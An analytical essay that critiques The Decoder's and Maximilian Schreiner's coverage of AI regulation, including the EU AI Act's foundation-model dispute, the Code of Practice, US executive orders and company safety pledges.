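# Maximilian Schreiner's reporting on AI regulation, the EU AI Act and governance

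## Who Maximilian Schreiner is and how their news reports are made

Maximilian Schreiner is a journalist and the managing editor of The Decoder, a news site about artificial intelligence (AI) that publishes in English and German. According to The Decoder's *About us*, Schreiner has covered AI for nearly a decade and also works for heise KI PRO, a service that explains AI to professionals in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Their background is in philosophy, and the profile on their author archive describes an interest in "questions of consciousness and whether machines truly think or just pretend to". Neither that profile nor a newer one on the staff page lists law or politics among Schreiner's subjects.

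Deep Content, a digital media company, publishes The Decoder from Hannover. It has belonged to heise medien, a large German technology publisher, since January 2024. An earlier staff page, with a Frankfurt address, described the team as free of ties to "a major publisher"; the current page describes it as editorially independent within the heise group. The Decoder's *Media Kit 2024* (2024), a brochure for advertisers, put annual page views at 3.5 million for the English edition and 2.0 million for the German one, and listed policy makers among its readers. Most of the audience therefore reads in English, and a good part of it lives in the United States, where few people know how the European Union makes law.

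Several of Schreiner's colleagues write about policy. Matthias Bastian, The Decoder's co-founder and publisher, wrote its May 2026 article on the postponement of the EU AI Act, according to the feed record behind *EU delays most AI regulation deadlines, eases rules for SMEs*, a page on the news aggregator PulseAugur. Manuel Uth, who studied philosophy and law and then worked in the public sector, covers AI's effects on society and the law. The earlier staff page also listed Kim as a regular contributor on ethical, economic and political questions. Any of them could have written an unsigned Decoder article on the AI Act, and Schreiner's position as managing editor is no reason to attribute it to Schreiner.

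### Shorts, full articles and bylines

The Decoder publishes news as "shorts" and full articles, and Schreiner writes both. A short is one or a few paragraphs, usually based on another outlet's report or a company's statement. A full article is longer and goes under a category such as "AI research". Between January 1 and January 5, 2025, Schreiner (2025) published ten full articles. Nine were about research, including a report on Meta's finding that language models fail complex tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and believe. The tenth was about Nvidia's acquisitions.

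Ten articles in five days is a fast pace, but not unusual for the site. *Das bringt generative KI wirklich*, Scheurenbrand and Danneberg's slides for a heise KI PRO webinar from about January 2025, lists a monthly output of 458 articles and translations for The Decoder and its sister site MIXED, 240 of them for The Decoder. The two sites shared 3.5 permanent editors and one freelancer, so each position produced about 100 pieces a month. Translations inflate the figure, since one story can count in both languages, and the slides also promote heise's own AI writing tool. But even at half that rate, an editor would finish two or three pieces every working day, which leaves little time for interviews or for reading a draft law.

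The Decoder uses AI for part of its writing. According to its *Review and ethics guidelines*, editors sometimes rework a first draft produced by a language model, and sometimes write the piece themselves and use a model to help edit it. Editors check every piece before publication, and the person named on it is responsible for its content regardless of how much AI was used. The guidelines also commit staff to going back to the original source and labeling opinion pieces as "commentary". In July 2025, The Decoder published a short item that gave the same news about the start-up Cognition twice in a row, first in a stiff version and then in a smoother one. This may be a trace of the process, as if someone had pasted in a revision and forgotten to delete the draft. A byline on The Decoder is therefore better evidence of who is responsible for a piece than of who chose a particular word.

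Archived copies often lack even the byline. It is missing from The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause*, on companies that wanted the AI Act delayed, and *EU AI act*, an explainer on the draft law. The Decoder's *The EU's AI Act pushes transparency but could overwhelm developers with paperwork* (2025), which draws on the lawyer Joerg Heidrich, lists only "THE DECODER" as the author.

The best evidence of who wrote an article is a name on the article itself. The next best is Schreiner's author archive, where the site collects Schreiner's pieces. A feed record like the one that names Bastian also helps, though an aggregator can make mistakes. Without any of these, the credit belongs to The Decoder. A headline and date make a safer reference than an archive page number, because new items push old ones onto later pages. For example, The Decoder's short item relaying Bloomberg's figures on spending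 by Elon Musk's company xAI appears on two differently numbered pages.

### Two shorts from Schreiner's archive

In July 2023 Schreiner published a four-sentence news item, "British stores turn to AI facial recognition against rising shoplifting rates", which ends with a credit to CNN. Simon Gordon, founder of the surveillance company Facewatch, reports "exponential" demand for a system that recognizes repeat shoplifters. After a theft, a store manager reviews the camera footage and logs the thief's image so the system can send an alert if the same face appears again. Critics say the technology violates privacy rights and often makes mistakes. Gordon replies that it is 99.85% accurate and stores data for only two weeks, half as long as ordinary security footage.

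Nothing in the item points to reporting beyond CNN's. Schreiner selected and ordered the material, though the order may also follow CNN's. He gives the critics one sentence and doesn't name them. He ends with Gordon's statement, introduced by "But", so the company's figure reads as the answer to the complaint about mistakes.

Whether it is a good answer depends on what Gordon's figure measures, which the 90-word short had no room to explain. If the system wrongly flags 0.15% of the faces it scans, a shop with 2,000 customers a day would flag three innocent people daily. If 0.15% of its alerts are wrong, false alarms would be rare. The figure fits both readings, and the short cites no independent test. Software also makes more errors when it compares a stranger's face with a whole watchlist than when it checks a face against one passport photo.

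The short also leaves out the law. AlgorithmWatch (2023), a Berlin group that studies automated decision-making, reported that Facewatch adds "persons of interest" to its watchlist every month from the wanted pages of the police and the charity Crimestoppers, so the list extends well beyond people whom a store manager has caught on camera. AlgorithmWatch also reported that in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority reprimanded a supermarket for using a similar system in 2019 and saw no legitimate grounds for it. Including that case would have supported the short's privacy objection with a regulator's decision.

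The insurance item is longer and explains more. In a short from about May 2025, Schreiner reported that insurers in the Lloyd's market in London had begun to offer policies specifically for damage from chatbot errors. The start-up Armilla developed the product, which covers legal fees and compensation if, for example, a customer sues over a chatbot's false answer. Schreiner gives the example of Air Canada, which had to honor a nonexistent discount that its chatbot had promised. According to Armilla, the policy would have applied in such a case if the bot had performed significantly below expectations.

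That condition is the most important detail in the item. The policy covers a decline in the model's performance, which is much narrower than covering its mistakes. For example, a chatbot might give a wrong answer in 5 of every 100 conversations when the policy starts and still do so a year later. A customer who acts on one of those answers may well sue, but the insurer might not have to pay because the chatbot has not become worse. Schreiner's opening sentence is about damage from chatbot errors in general, which implies broader coverage. The closing sentence states the limit, so a careful reader will understand what the policy covers.

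All the claims about the product come from its seller. The short names Armilla and its chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, who hopes that insurance will make it easier for businesses to adopt AI, but it names no news outlet. It may once have had a credit underneath, since an archived copy of a January 2025 short by Schreiner on a voice model has a source line, for the platform Hugging Face, that copies of other shorts lack. It is therefore unclear whether Schreiner added the Air Canada example or it came with the story. The short leaves out the price of the cover and the method for deciding what counts as "expectations". It also leaves out who made Air Canada pay and on what legal ground. Those details connect the story to regulation, because a company that must answer for its chatbot's promises has a reason to buy insurance even where no law on AI exists.

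### How much of the archive concerns policy

The Facewatch and Lloyd's stories are not typical of what Schreiner publishes. Fourteen archive pages contain 47 different pieces dated from 2023 to September 2025, 40 of them from 2025. Two of the 47 (about 4%) are plainly about government policy, and four more touch on it, for a total of about 13%. None is about the EU AI Act.

Schreiner's name appears on the pages of only 25 of the 47 pieces. Only one of these is plainly about policy, a July 2025 short relaying a Reuters report on planned executive orders to speed up the building of AI data centers in the United States. Three others, on Facewatch, Lloyd's, and the departure of OpenAI's head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, touch on policy. The remaining 22 pieces are on pages without a name. Among these, The Decoder summarized another Reuters report, on planned US export rules for AI chips,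 and in July 2025 reported on Elsa, an AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration uses to help evaluate new drugs. Employees had told CNN that Elsa regularly invents studies. The Decoder added that the United States has no binding rules for AI in healthcare. Few other shorts about products in the sample describe the relevant law.

The percentages are rough because the archive runs to dozens of pages and ten of the 47 pieces sampled come from one holiday week of research news. Still, most of the sample covers product launches, company deals and research papers. Even a September 2025 item in The Decoder on the US Army's contracts for mixed-reality headsets is about who won the contracts and what the devices will do.

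### The AI Act in outline

The policy articles assume some knowledge of how the EU regulates AI. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, trace its structure to Europe's product-safety law. The Act sorts AI systems into tiers of risk, with more duties for the higher tiers. It bans a few practices. It allows high-risk systems on the market, but their providers must find and reduce foreseeable dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights, manage their data properly and keep logs of what the systems do. Low-risk systems are subject to few or no requirements.

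Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mostly on its purpose. The list includes AI for education, employment, credit scoring and law enforcement, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). Providers of these systems originally had until August 2, 2026 to comply, but an amendment moved the deadline to December 2, 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys and medical devices, the deadline is now August 2, 2028. Companies can show compliance by following European technical standards. The European Commission explains that this gives them a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume the system meets the requirements unless there is evidence against it.

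The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws such as the AI Act, which it published in draft in April 2021. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then each work out changes, and both must accept the same text before it becomes law. To agree on that text, negotiators from all three institutions meet behind closed doors in talks called a trilogue. The talks can alter a law substantially, and *The Dawn of Regulated AI* (2024) devotes much of its analysis to what changed in the AI Act along the way. A few large member states can hold up a deal at this stage if they share an objection, because the Council needs their votes.

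The risk tiers work well for a system with one purpose but less well for a large language model, which can both write recipes and rank job applicants. The final Act regulates both uses and models. Under its rules on use, an employer's hiring tool is high-risk and a recipe writer is not, even if the same model runs both. Its rules on models give developers duties before anyone has decided what to use a model for. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers an output from an input, and a general-purpose AI model as one that has learned from a large amount of data and can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In 2023 most people called such models foundation models. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate possible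 large-scale harm, and ensure cybersecurity.

Whether the law covers uses of AI or the models themselves determines which companies carry the burden. If it covers only uses, a small firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model must vouch for a system whose inner workings it cannot inspect. If it covers models, the burden falls on the few developers that train them, including the European start-ups that hope to catch up with American rivals. France, Germany and Italy took a position on this choice during the trilogue in autumn 2023, and The Decoder covered it that November.

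## The dispute over foundation models in the EU AI Act

France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on foundation models on Saturday, November 18, 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The trilogue that was supposed to finish the AI Act was less than three weeks away. The Decoder covered the paper in *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. The archived copy has no byline or date, and nothing else connects it with Schreiner, so the article and its mistakes are attributed here to The Decoder.

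Until that month, the negotiators had been moving toward a system of tiers, with stricter rules for the most powerful models. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council, wanted those rules to include red-team testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or cause harm) before release and outside audits afterward. Then, at a meeting of a Council technical committee on November 9, several governments opposed any regulation of foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss, according to Tech Policy Press.

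### What the three governments proposed

In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), the governments of Italy, France and Germany called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The phrase is close to a contradiction. The only plainly mandatory part of the plan was that every developer of a foundation model would have to write a model card (a fact sheet about the model) and make it available. The governments suggested that the card include the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended uses and known limits, the results of bias studies, and security red-team testing. Otherwise, the card would follow developers' own best practices.

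An "AI governance body" could help write guidelines and check the cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected violations. No sanctions would apply at first. After an observation period, they could be introduced only if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency rules without correcting the breaches, and only after officials had analyzed the failures and assessed the impact of a sanction system. Developers could not be sanctioned for a dangerous model if they described it candidly on its card.

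The governments also rejected tiers outright. In their view, the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", so the law should regulate what people do with a model. The draft Act already did so for high-risk uses such as hiring. The governments did not want to write "un-tested norms" into law for a technology that was changing every few months, and wanted European companies to be able to compete globally. Germany's Economy Ministry went further. In *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*, Rinke (2023) reported for Reuters that the ministry held that the state should not separately regulate the development of models that were not yet in use or on the market.

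The argument's weak point is its assumption that whoever applies a model can also make it safe. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, disputes this in its reply, *Protect the EU AI Act*. If the training data is biased, a firm that builds a product on the model can test for the bias and work around some of it, but it cannot retrain the model. A flaw in one foundation model also spreads to every product that uses it. The institute noted that the European Digital SME Alliance had made the same complaint on behalf of 45,000 businesses. Light regulation is supposed to help companies like these.

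The governments did leave room for rules on general-purpose AI systems, meaning finished products. Meyer (2023) explained in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the law would, for example, cover OpenAI's ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model underneath. This would have changed less than it seems for OpenAI, which makes both, but it would have mattered much more to the small companies that build on GPT-4.

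The institute's other objections concern enforcement. Companies can ignore a voluntary code or leave it, as X (formerly Twitter) left the EU's code on disinformation. Model cards were not new, since Google researchers had introduced them in 2019 and many developers already published them. They also rely on the developer's assessment of its own work. The institute overstated its case somewhat when it wrote that the three governments wanted to exempt foundation models "from regulation entirely", because a compulsory card and a body to check it amount to some regulation. It also saw no clear way to detect breaches, although the governments had at least proposed a channel for reporting them.

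Members of Parliament were also unhappy. Axel Voss, a German member, replied that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, "which is exactly what we ask for in the AI Act". If Voss was right, the two sides were closer on what developers should do than on whether those duties should be enforceable. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, cited the turmoil at OpenAI, whose board had just dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He told Reuters, in a story carried by Fortune (2023), that Europe could not rely on "voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders". Such an agreement may not last if the leader who made it is suddenly dismissed.

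### The Decoder's article and its sources

The Decoder's article is a decent one-minute summary. It draws on and credits a Reuters report and Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Its second sentence gives the main point, which is self-regulation instead of binding rules, with no sanctions at first. The article also explains model cards and relays Euractiv's report of a plan to publish suspected violations.

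Some of the details are wrong, and most of the errors came from Reuters, whose story went through several versions. The Commission had introduced the first draft of the AI Act in April 2021 (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, 2024), and in June 2023 Parliament only adopted its own position on it. But in Rinke's text, apparently an early version, Parliament "presented" an AI Act in June. The version on Euronews, whose wording is closest to The Decoder's, has the same mistake, and The Decoder wrote "The European Parliament's AI Act, unveiled in June". What seems to be a later version, Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023), omits the sentence and quotes the joint paper directly.

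The mistake matters because readers who believe that Parliament wrote the Act will see France, Germany and Italy only as trying to weaken it, and will miss part of their case. The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI by its applications. Parliament added duties for foundation models later, after ChatGPT had appeared. The three governments could therefore present themselves as defenders of the original design, and they opened their paper by welcoming the Commission's proposal.

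The Decoder also wrongly reported that a European authority could be set up if violations came to light after a certain period. In the joint paper, repeated violations could lead to sanctions, but the governance body doesn't depend on violations. Reuters had put the two points in neighboring sentences, and The Decoder seems to have merged them.

The Decoder also reported that the governments worried a code binding only the big American providers would make customers trust smaller European ones less. The joint paper contains nothing like this argument. Rinke attributed it to the three governments, and an official may well have made it. The Decoder's guidelines require staff to go back to the original source. The news service Table.Media hosted the joint paper, though perhaps not yet when The Decoder published its article.

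The only politician The Decoder quoted is Volker Wissing, then Germany's digital minister, who wanted to regulate applications in order "to play in the top AI league", and no opponent appears in the article. Euractiv quoted a parliament official's reaction, "This is a declaration of war", and Euronews reported that members walked out of a meeting. The Decoder wrote in its headline that the governments "join forces", which makes the paper sound like a step toward agreement. Agence Europe's headline on the same document described them as uniting "to oppose rules on foundation models", which was closer to how the rest of Brussels took it.

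The Decoder's article also leaves out Aleph Alpha and Mistral, the German and French developers at the center of the dispute, probably because its source did. None of the three Reuters versions names them. The Wissing quotation also came from Reuters. The Decoder has German roots and specializes in AI companies. It could have told its mostly English-speaking readers who Aleph Alpha was and why a German minister might care, which would have been more useful than the quotation.

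### The companies with a stake

Aleph Alpha had funding from SAP and Bosch, two of Germany's largest companies, and an enthusiastic supporter in the German government, as Meyer reported. Mistral's cofounder Cédric O, who had been Emmanuel Macron's digital minister until 2022, handled the company's lobbying. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, publicly objected to a former minister lobbying on the same subject. O had also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and "technological sovereignty", according to Social Europe. In October 2023, French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives to discuss AI. Afterward, Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly" rules that would extend to general-purpose AI.

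European businesses were divided, however. The creative industries wanted rules for foundation models, largely because they hoped to learn whose work the developers had used to train them.

There is stronger evidence that Aleph Alpha and Mistral wanted the governments to change course than that they caused the change. Ministers who hope for a domestic AI industry are easily persuaded. Oddly, the large American companies had pushed for the same position earlier. Microsoft and Google had both argued that the strictest duties should fall on whoever puts AI to a high-risk use, not on the often larger company that builds the general-purpose system. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME report based on European Commission documents, showed that OpenAI had made the same argument.

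The main document is a seven-page white paper that OpenAI sent to EU officials in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, though it conceded that customers could use it in high-risk ways. The company asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classed AI as high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. It also wanted exceptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions. Lawmakers dropped the amendment and added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights.

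They did, but other companies had asked for much the same, and the documents don't show whose request persuaded the lawmakers. The text TIME called final was also only Parliament's version, and the trilogue was still to come. That version included some duties for foundation models, such as risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that the company had supported the separate category for these models. By November, the three governments were asking for less regulation of foundation models than Parliament had approved.

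In October 2023, Google published *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, a paper for the negotiators that discusses how to decide which models belong in a stricter tier. One proposed criterion was the amount of computation used in training. Google argued that a threshold based on computation would treat two models trained with the same amount alike, even if one had carefully checked data and continuous safety tests and the other had neither. It also pointed out that better training methods let smaller models match larger ones, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. Google preferred to judge models by their performance in tests, as cars are judged in crash tests.

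The analogy is good, but Google weakened it in the same paper by admitting that the tests were not yet well established. Google also opposed a general requirement to allow outside testing, citing trade secrets and a shortage of qualified people. Crash tests are convincing largely because someone other than the carmaker can run them. Computation is a crude measure, but an authority can check it before there is agreement on good tests.

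Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), a campaign group's study of lobbying records, found that technology companies had disproportionate and often top-level access to officials throughout 2023. It concluded in November that they had "largely succeeded" in keeping requirements for foundation models out of the Act, but this conclusion was premature. Searches found no article by The Decoder on OpenAI's white paper or Google's paper.

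### The rules of December 2023

Negotiators met at 3 p.m. on December 6 and talked for 22 hours before taking a break. By then, Agence Europe reported, they had settled the rules for foundation models. The Act regulates these models after all, in two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has documentation and copyright duties, and providers of models with systemic risk have additional safety duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the kind of threshold Google had opposed. Soon after the deal, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* noted that matching systemic risk to a model's capabilities remains difficult.

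The three governments formally lost, since the Act includes both the binding rules for models and the tiers they had opposed. But the content of the rules is closer to their proposal than the structure is. *Foundation Models and the EU AI Act*, by a Stanford-led team, sorts the Act's requirements for foundation model developers by type. Of the 31 requirements, 27 (87%) are disclosures, and only one obliges a developer to inform the public.

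Most of the information goes to regulators or to companies that build on the model. The small firm with the hiring tool benefits because it now has a right to learn about the component it depends on. A journalist or a job applicant gets much less. Agence Europe took the joint paper to mean that developers would publish their model cards. If so, the weaker proposal would have given the public more to read, but nobody could have punished a developer for leaving things out.

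A count like this gives every requirement equal weight, though a single one, the duty to reduce systemic risks, could cost a company more than filling out a dozen forms. Still, the figures make it hard to describe the final rules as a ban on building large models in Europe, which is roughly what some of the lobbying had predicted.

### The Code of Practice and its critic

The Act does not specify what counts as a good evaluation or sufficient documentation. The voluntary Code of Practice of 2025 fills this gap by showing providers one way to meet their legal duties. Despite the similar name, it has little in common with the codes of conduct of 2023, because it is now backed by a binding law. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act and work out its own method for doing so.

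The Decoder published a harsh assessment of the Code on August 5, 2025. The criticism is the lawyer Joerg Heidrich's and is not evidence of Schreiner's views. A reader could easily miss this because the article names Heidrich only in the introduction and then presents opinions as fact, for example that the Code "reads like a case study in overregulation". The archived copy also lacks the "commentary" label that the site's guidelines require.

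Heidrich's best argument is that the Code goes further than the law. It calls for safeguards to keep providers' models from reproducing copyrighted training material in an infringing way, and for independent outside evaluators of the riskiest models. According to Heidrich, the Act requires neither. A document meant to explain a law shouldn't add to it, even if signing is optional, because regulators may come to treat the Code as the normal standard. Heidrich also doubts that enough qualified and independent evaluators exist, a concern Google had raised two years earlier.

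The complaint about paperwork is weaker. Heidrich objects to a long documentation form that covers details such as exact parameter counts, training times and computation. But by Heidrich's own account, many of the most demanding entries go only to the EU's AI Office and national regulators, so competitors don't see them. The parameter count was also on the sample model card that France, Germany and Italy offered in 2023 as the light alternative to regulation.

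Heidrich also warns that start-ups may find the 40-page safety chapter impossible to follow, but the chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Heidrich expects it to cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, X, Meta and Mistral, and of these only Mistral could plausibly have this problem. A typical European start-up builds on other companies' models and is more likely to receive the documentation than to write it.

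The article includes no defender of the Code, though the Code is not hard to defend. Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, made part of the case while companies were still applying to join the groups that would draft it. In The News International's *Tech giants push to dilute Europe’s AI Act*, he complained that AI companies were "going out of their way to avoid transparency" and saw the Act as the best chance to change that. The Future of Life Institute's argument against model cards, that developers have an incentive to rate their own models favorably, also supports using outside evaluators. Under the Code, signatories also know in advance which documents a regulator will want.

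On balance, Heidrich is persuasive about the Code's legal overreach and its vague copyright rules, which require "state of the art" measures without clearly defining the term. The prediction that development will slow "to a crawl" was a guess, and the article gives no figures for compliance costs.

### Enforcement in December 2026

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate these models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

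The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that is now law, has meanwhile postponed the deadlines for high-risk applications. Germany again pressed for lighter rules, this time on behalf of its manufacturers. Chancellor Friedrich Merz backed a plan to let products such as machinery and medical devices follow their own sector's safety law instead of the AI Act, and Siemens wanted an end to "double regulation", according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. Benifei, still Parliament's lead negotiator on AI, replied that a complete shift would split one law into "twelve separate compliance logics".

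The talks broke down over this question in the spring, and The EU AI Act Newsletter relayed a report that Merz did not even have the support of the Social Democrats in the governing coalition. The amendment still entered into force on July 27, 2026, days before the old deadline. It added a ban on AI "nudification" apps that has applied since December 2.

In 2023, France, Germany and Italy asked for rules on applications and none on models. The result is nearly the opposite. As of December 2026, the Commission can fine the developer of a model, while most duties for high-risk applications are still at least a year away.

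## US executive action, company pledges and international summits

In July 2023 Schreiner reported in a four-sentence short that Dave Willner had stepped down as OpenAI's head of trust and safety after a year and a half and become an adviser to the company. Willner had previously led trust and safety teams, which deal mainly with people who misuse a product, at Facebook and Airbnb. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had young children and "a super intense job", and had to put one of them first. Schreiner wrote that the departure "occurs at a critical time for AI", because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was meeting with the White House alongside other executives to discuss safety and transparency. The headline, "As AI safety concerns mount, OpenAI's trust and safety head steps down", makes the same connection.

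The short contains no evidence that Willner left because of those concerns, or that OpenAI was neglecting safety just as it made promises about it, though a reader could easily conclude either. Schreiner quotes no colleague or critic, and the "as" in the headline establishes only that two things happened at about the same time. To his credit, Schreiner gives Willner's explanation in Willner's own words and before the political context.

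One of the promises from the White House talks was to empower trust and safety teams, and OpenAI made it in the same month that it announced a change at the top of its own team. The short leaves out this connection, which would have been a good reason to put the two events side by side without speculating about Willner's motives.

### The voluntary commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments that July. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined a year later. The companies promised to red-team their models, share information about risks with governments and each other, and protect model weights (the parameters), because a thief who copies them can run the model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can and can't do,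 and research social risks. The eighth commitment was to use AI for problems such as climate change and cancer.

The Decoder covered the first round in an article by Matthias Bastian, whom the author note identifies by first name and position. The article lists the promises clearly and explains that they were a stopgap until Congress passed a law. It ends by citing unnamed critics who doubt that a pledge is enough to hold a company accountable. It doesn't mention that the July version applied only to future models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4, so the commitments covered no model that the public could use when the companies signed.

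A later study supported the critics. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. They searched the public documents of all 16 signatories, up to the end of 2024, for evidence of each. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had had only about five months to act on its promises. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

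These scores measure what companies disclose, which only partly reflects what they do. A zero means the researchers found no sufficient document, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company that protects its model weights very well might have kept the details secret for good reason. Some signatories hardly develop models. The scores therefore don't show that the companies broke almost half their promises. High scores are also hard to interpret, because a company can earn a point for something it would have done anyway.

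Wang and colleagues criticize the White House most strongly, because it created no way to monitor the commitments. They suggest that signatories to any future pledge publish a report after six months on what they did about each promise. These reports would take little effort and would have made the study much easier.

### The Decoder on Biden's executive order

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order directing federal agencies to regulate parts of AI development. The Decoder's *President Biden's AI executive order aims to secure America's future* summarizes the order at some length. Neither of the two archived copies has a byline, and nothing else confirms that Schreiner wrote the article.

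The Decoder's article closely follows the government's fact sheet, and one copy credits "Whitehouse.gov". The fact sheet, as reposted by the patient-safety organization PSMF, introduces the order with six aims, from safety standards to American global leadership. The Decoder's second sentence lists the same six in the same sequence. Its headline also presents the order's purpose as the government did.

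The most important measure in the article requires developers of foundation models that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health to notify the government and share the results of red-team testing. It rests on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. The Decoder correctly reported this duty but wrote that companies must give notice "when the model is trained", which could mean after training. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) also covers companies that have only shown an intent to develop such a model, and requires them to report both planned and ongoing training. They must also report who holds the model weights and how the weights are protected.

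The article leaves out the thresholds that determined which companies had to report. The order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, until the Commerce Department defined a better one. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because a much smaller model could be dangerous in that field. Owners of computing clusters that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report. Running continuously at that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

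The Decoder's article omits these numbers, so the duty it describes seems to depend on someone's judgment of what counts as a serious risk. The numbers let a developer estimate in advance whether it had to report. The threshold would also have helped European readers a few weeks later, when the EU settled on 10^25 operations for its presumption of systemic risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's presumption but would have stayed below the American threshold.

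The Decoder also reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would set red-teaming standards "to ensure safety before AI systems are made available to the public". The order told NIST to write guidelines to help developers do their own testing, and the reporting duty gave the government information about the results. Release did not depend on those results, although the quoted wording may suggest that a model had to pass a government test first.

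The Decoder gets one name wrong, calling the order's "Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board" the "AI Safety and Protection Panel". The board is a committee of experts created to advise the Department of Homeland Security and the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Anyone who searches for it under The Decoder's name will have trouble finding it. The article's opening list also changes the fact sheet's "safety and security" to "safety and reliability", and "civil rights" to "civil liberties", which means something different in American usage. Translation could explain these changes, since the German word *Sicherheit* means both safety and security. But no German version is available to compare, and a writer or a language model paraphrasing in English could have made the same changes.

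The article includes no views from critics, companies or other outside experts. Criticism was available within days. The Markup (2023), an investigative technology news outlet, called the order broad but said it was limited by the lack of comprehensive federal legislation. The Decoder touched on this when it mentioned that Biden was asking Congress for a privacy law. It could have added that an executive order can't create such a law and that the next president could cancel the order with a signature.

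### Trump's orders and Schreiner's one report

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on returning to office in January 2025. Days later, he signed a replacement that called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2025). The companies' 2023 pledges, though weaker than Biden's order, were still in place, partly because they had never depended on a president's order.

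Searches found no report by Schreiner on the revocation. The Decoder mentioned it six months later in an unsigned article on Trump's AI plan. It explained that Biden had "prioritized safety" and restricted exports of AI chips, while Trump wanted to sell allies complete packages of American hardware, software and models.

Schreiner's one confirmed report on Trump's executive orders is the July 2025 short about data centers. Schreiner wrote that the planned orders would give data centers easier access to the power grid and make federal land available for them. The administration was also considering faster permits under a nationwide framework for water rights. Schreiner included the objection that the grid is already overburdened and new energy projects face long waits, but attributed it only to "critics".

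That objection deserved more space because it affects whether the plan could work. An order can open federal land quickly, but a data center built there still needs electricity. If new power plants wait years for a connection, easier grid access may only move data centers ahead of other customers. The short gives some useful background, including the energy emergency Trump had declared and his support for Stargate, a data-center project with OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. It treats AI policy entirely as a question of building faster, which is a fair account of these orders.

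In September 2025, a short reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, had ordered Google, OpenAI, Meta, Snap, xAI and Character Technologies to explain how they test, monitor and restrict chatbots to protect minors. The short is on one of the archive pages that lack Schreiner's name. It notes that the inquiry was for research but could lead to enforcement. It also mentions a lawsuit by parents who allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts. Including the lawsuit is easier to defend than the juxtaposition in the Willner item, because the lawsuit and the inquiry concern the same danger.

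### State laws and the review of new models

Trump's next major order, dated December 11, 2025, targeted state AI laws. With no general federal law on AI, some states had passed their own, and companies complained about having to follow many different rules. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and money. Axios reported that it gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an "AI Litigation Task Force" to challenge state laws in court, for example by arguing that they unconstitutionally regulate trade between states. The commerce secretary was to identify the laws that conflicted with the order. *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework”* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, quotes the order's stated goal of "a minimally burdensome national policy framework".

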